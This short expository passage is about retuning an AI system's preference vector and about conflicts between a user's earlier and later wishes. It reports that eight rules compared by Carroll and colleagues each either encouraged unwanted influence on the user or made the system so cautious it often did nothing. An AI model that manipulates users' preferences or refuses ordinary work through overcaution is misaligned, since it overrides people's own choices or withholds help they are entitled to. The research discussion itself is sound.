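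Tuning again takes fairly little work in Minecraft and leaves the old vector intact. But it doesn't settle which preferences should count when a person's earlier and later wishes conflict, as when someone asks an assistant to refuse their future requests for unhealthy food and then orders some. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible rules, and each either encouraged unwanted influence or made the system so cautious that it often did nothing. Keeping both vectors, with the date and the question behind each set of comparisons, would at least let the user choose which vector to use.
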